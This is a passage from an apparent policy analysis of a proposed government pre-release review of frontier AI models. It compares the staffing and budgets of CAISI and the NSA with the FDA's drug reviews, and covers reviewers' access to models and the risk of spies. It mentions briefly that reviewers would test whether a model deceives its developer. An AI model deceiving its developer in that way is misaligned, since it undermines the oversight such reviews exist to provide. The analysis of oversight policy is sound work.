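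At $400,000 a year per person, including overheads, 200 people would cost $80 million, or about $3.3 million per model before computing costs. A fee of this size has a precedent, since the FDA charged about $4.3 million in 2025 to review a drug application with clinical data. It would also be small for a company that spends hundreds of millions on training. Recruiting the people would be harder than paying for them. Lorica doubts that government agencies can hire enough experts, and ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory.

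The obvious civilian candidate to run an AI gate is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it is far smaller than the FDA. Congress provided up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in fiscal 2024, and its staff has probably been a few dozen people. The FDA's budget that year was about $7 billion, nearly half of it from industry fees, and its drug centre had more than 5,000 employees before layoffs in 2025.

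The FDA also has far more to do than CAISI, which would need to cover only a handful of companies. Each year the FDA's drug centre receives well over a thousand new INDs and approves around 50 new drugs, and it also supervises thousands of products already on sale. But on the estimate above, CAISI could barely staff one full review at a time.

The NSA has many more people and knows a lot about hacking, which is presumably why the executive order gives it the main role. It has less obvious expertise in biology or in testing whether a model deceives its developer. It also works in secret. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments days after Trump signed the order, so outsiders may not be able to judge how good the government's reviews are.

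Staff reviewing a model can do little without access to it. They would need the version the developer plans to release, a version with its safeguards turned off, and the company's best harness. To judge training or internal use, they would also need records of what the model had done inside the company. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that companies now decide what to share with evaluators one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. The American AI Security Act would require developers to provide access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk reports that Josh Gottheimer, the bill's Democratic sponsor, thinks private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

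A reviewer with access to every leading company's unreleased models would be a prime target for spies. It would have to spend some of the 30 days and much of its budget protecting the models. Testing on the developer's computers would avoid making another copy of the weights, but it would let the company watch the tests.

A missed review deadline would matter more under the American AI Security Act than under an IND, where the ethics committee can still refuse to approve the trial and volunteers can still refuse to take part. If the NSA didn't finish its review in time, the public could be using the model the next day, and the only completed assessment might be the developer's own.
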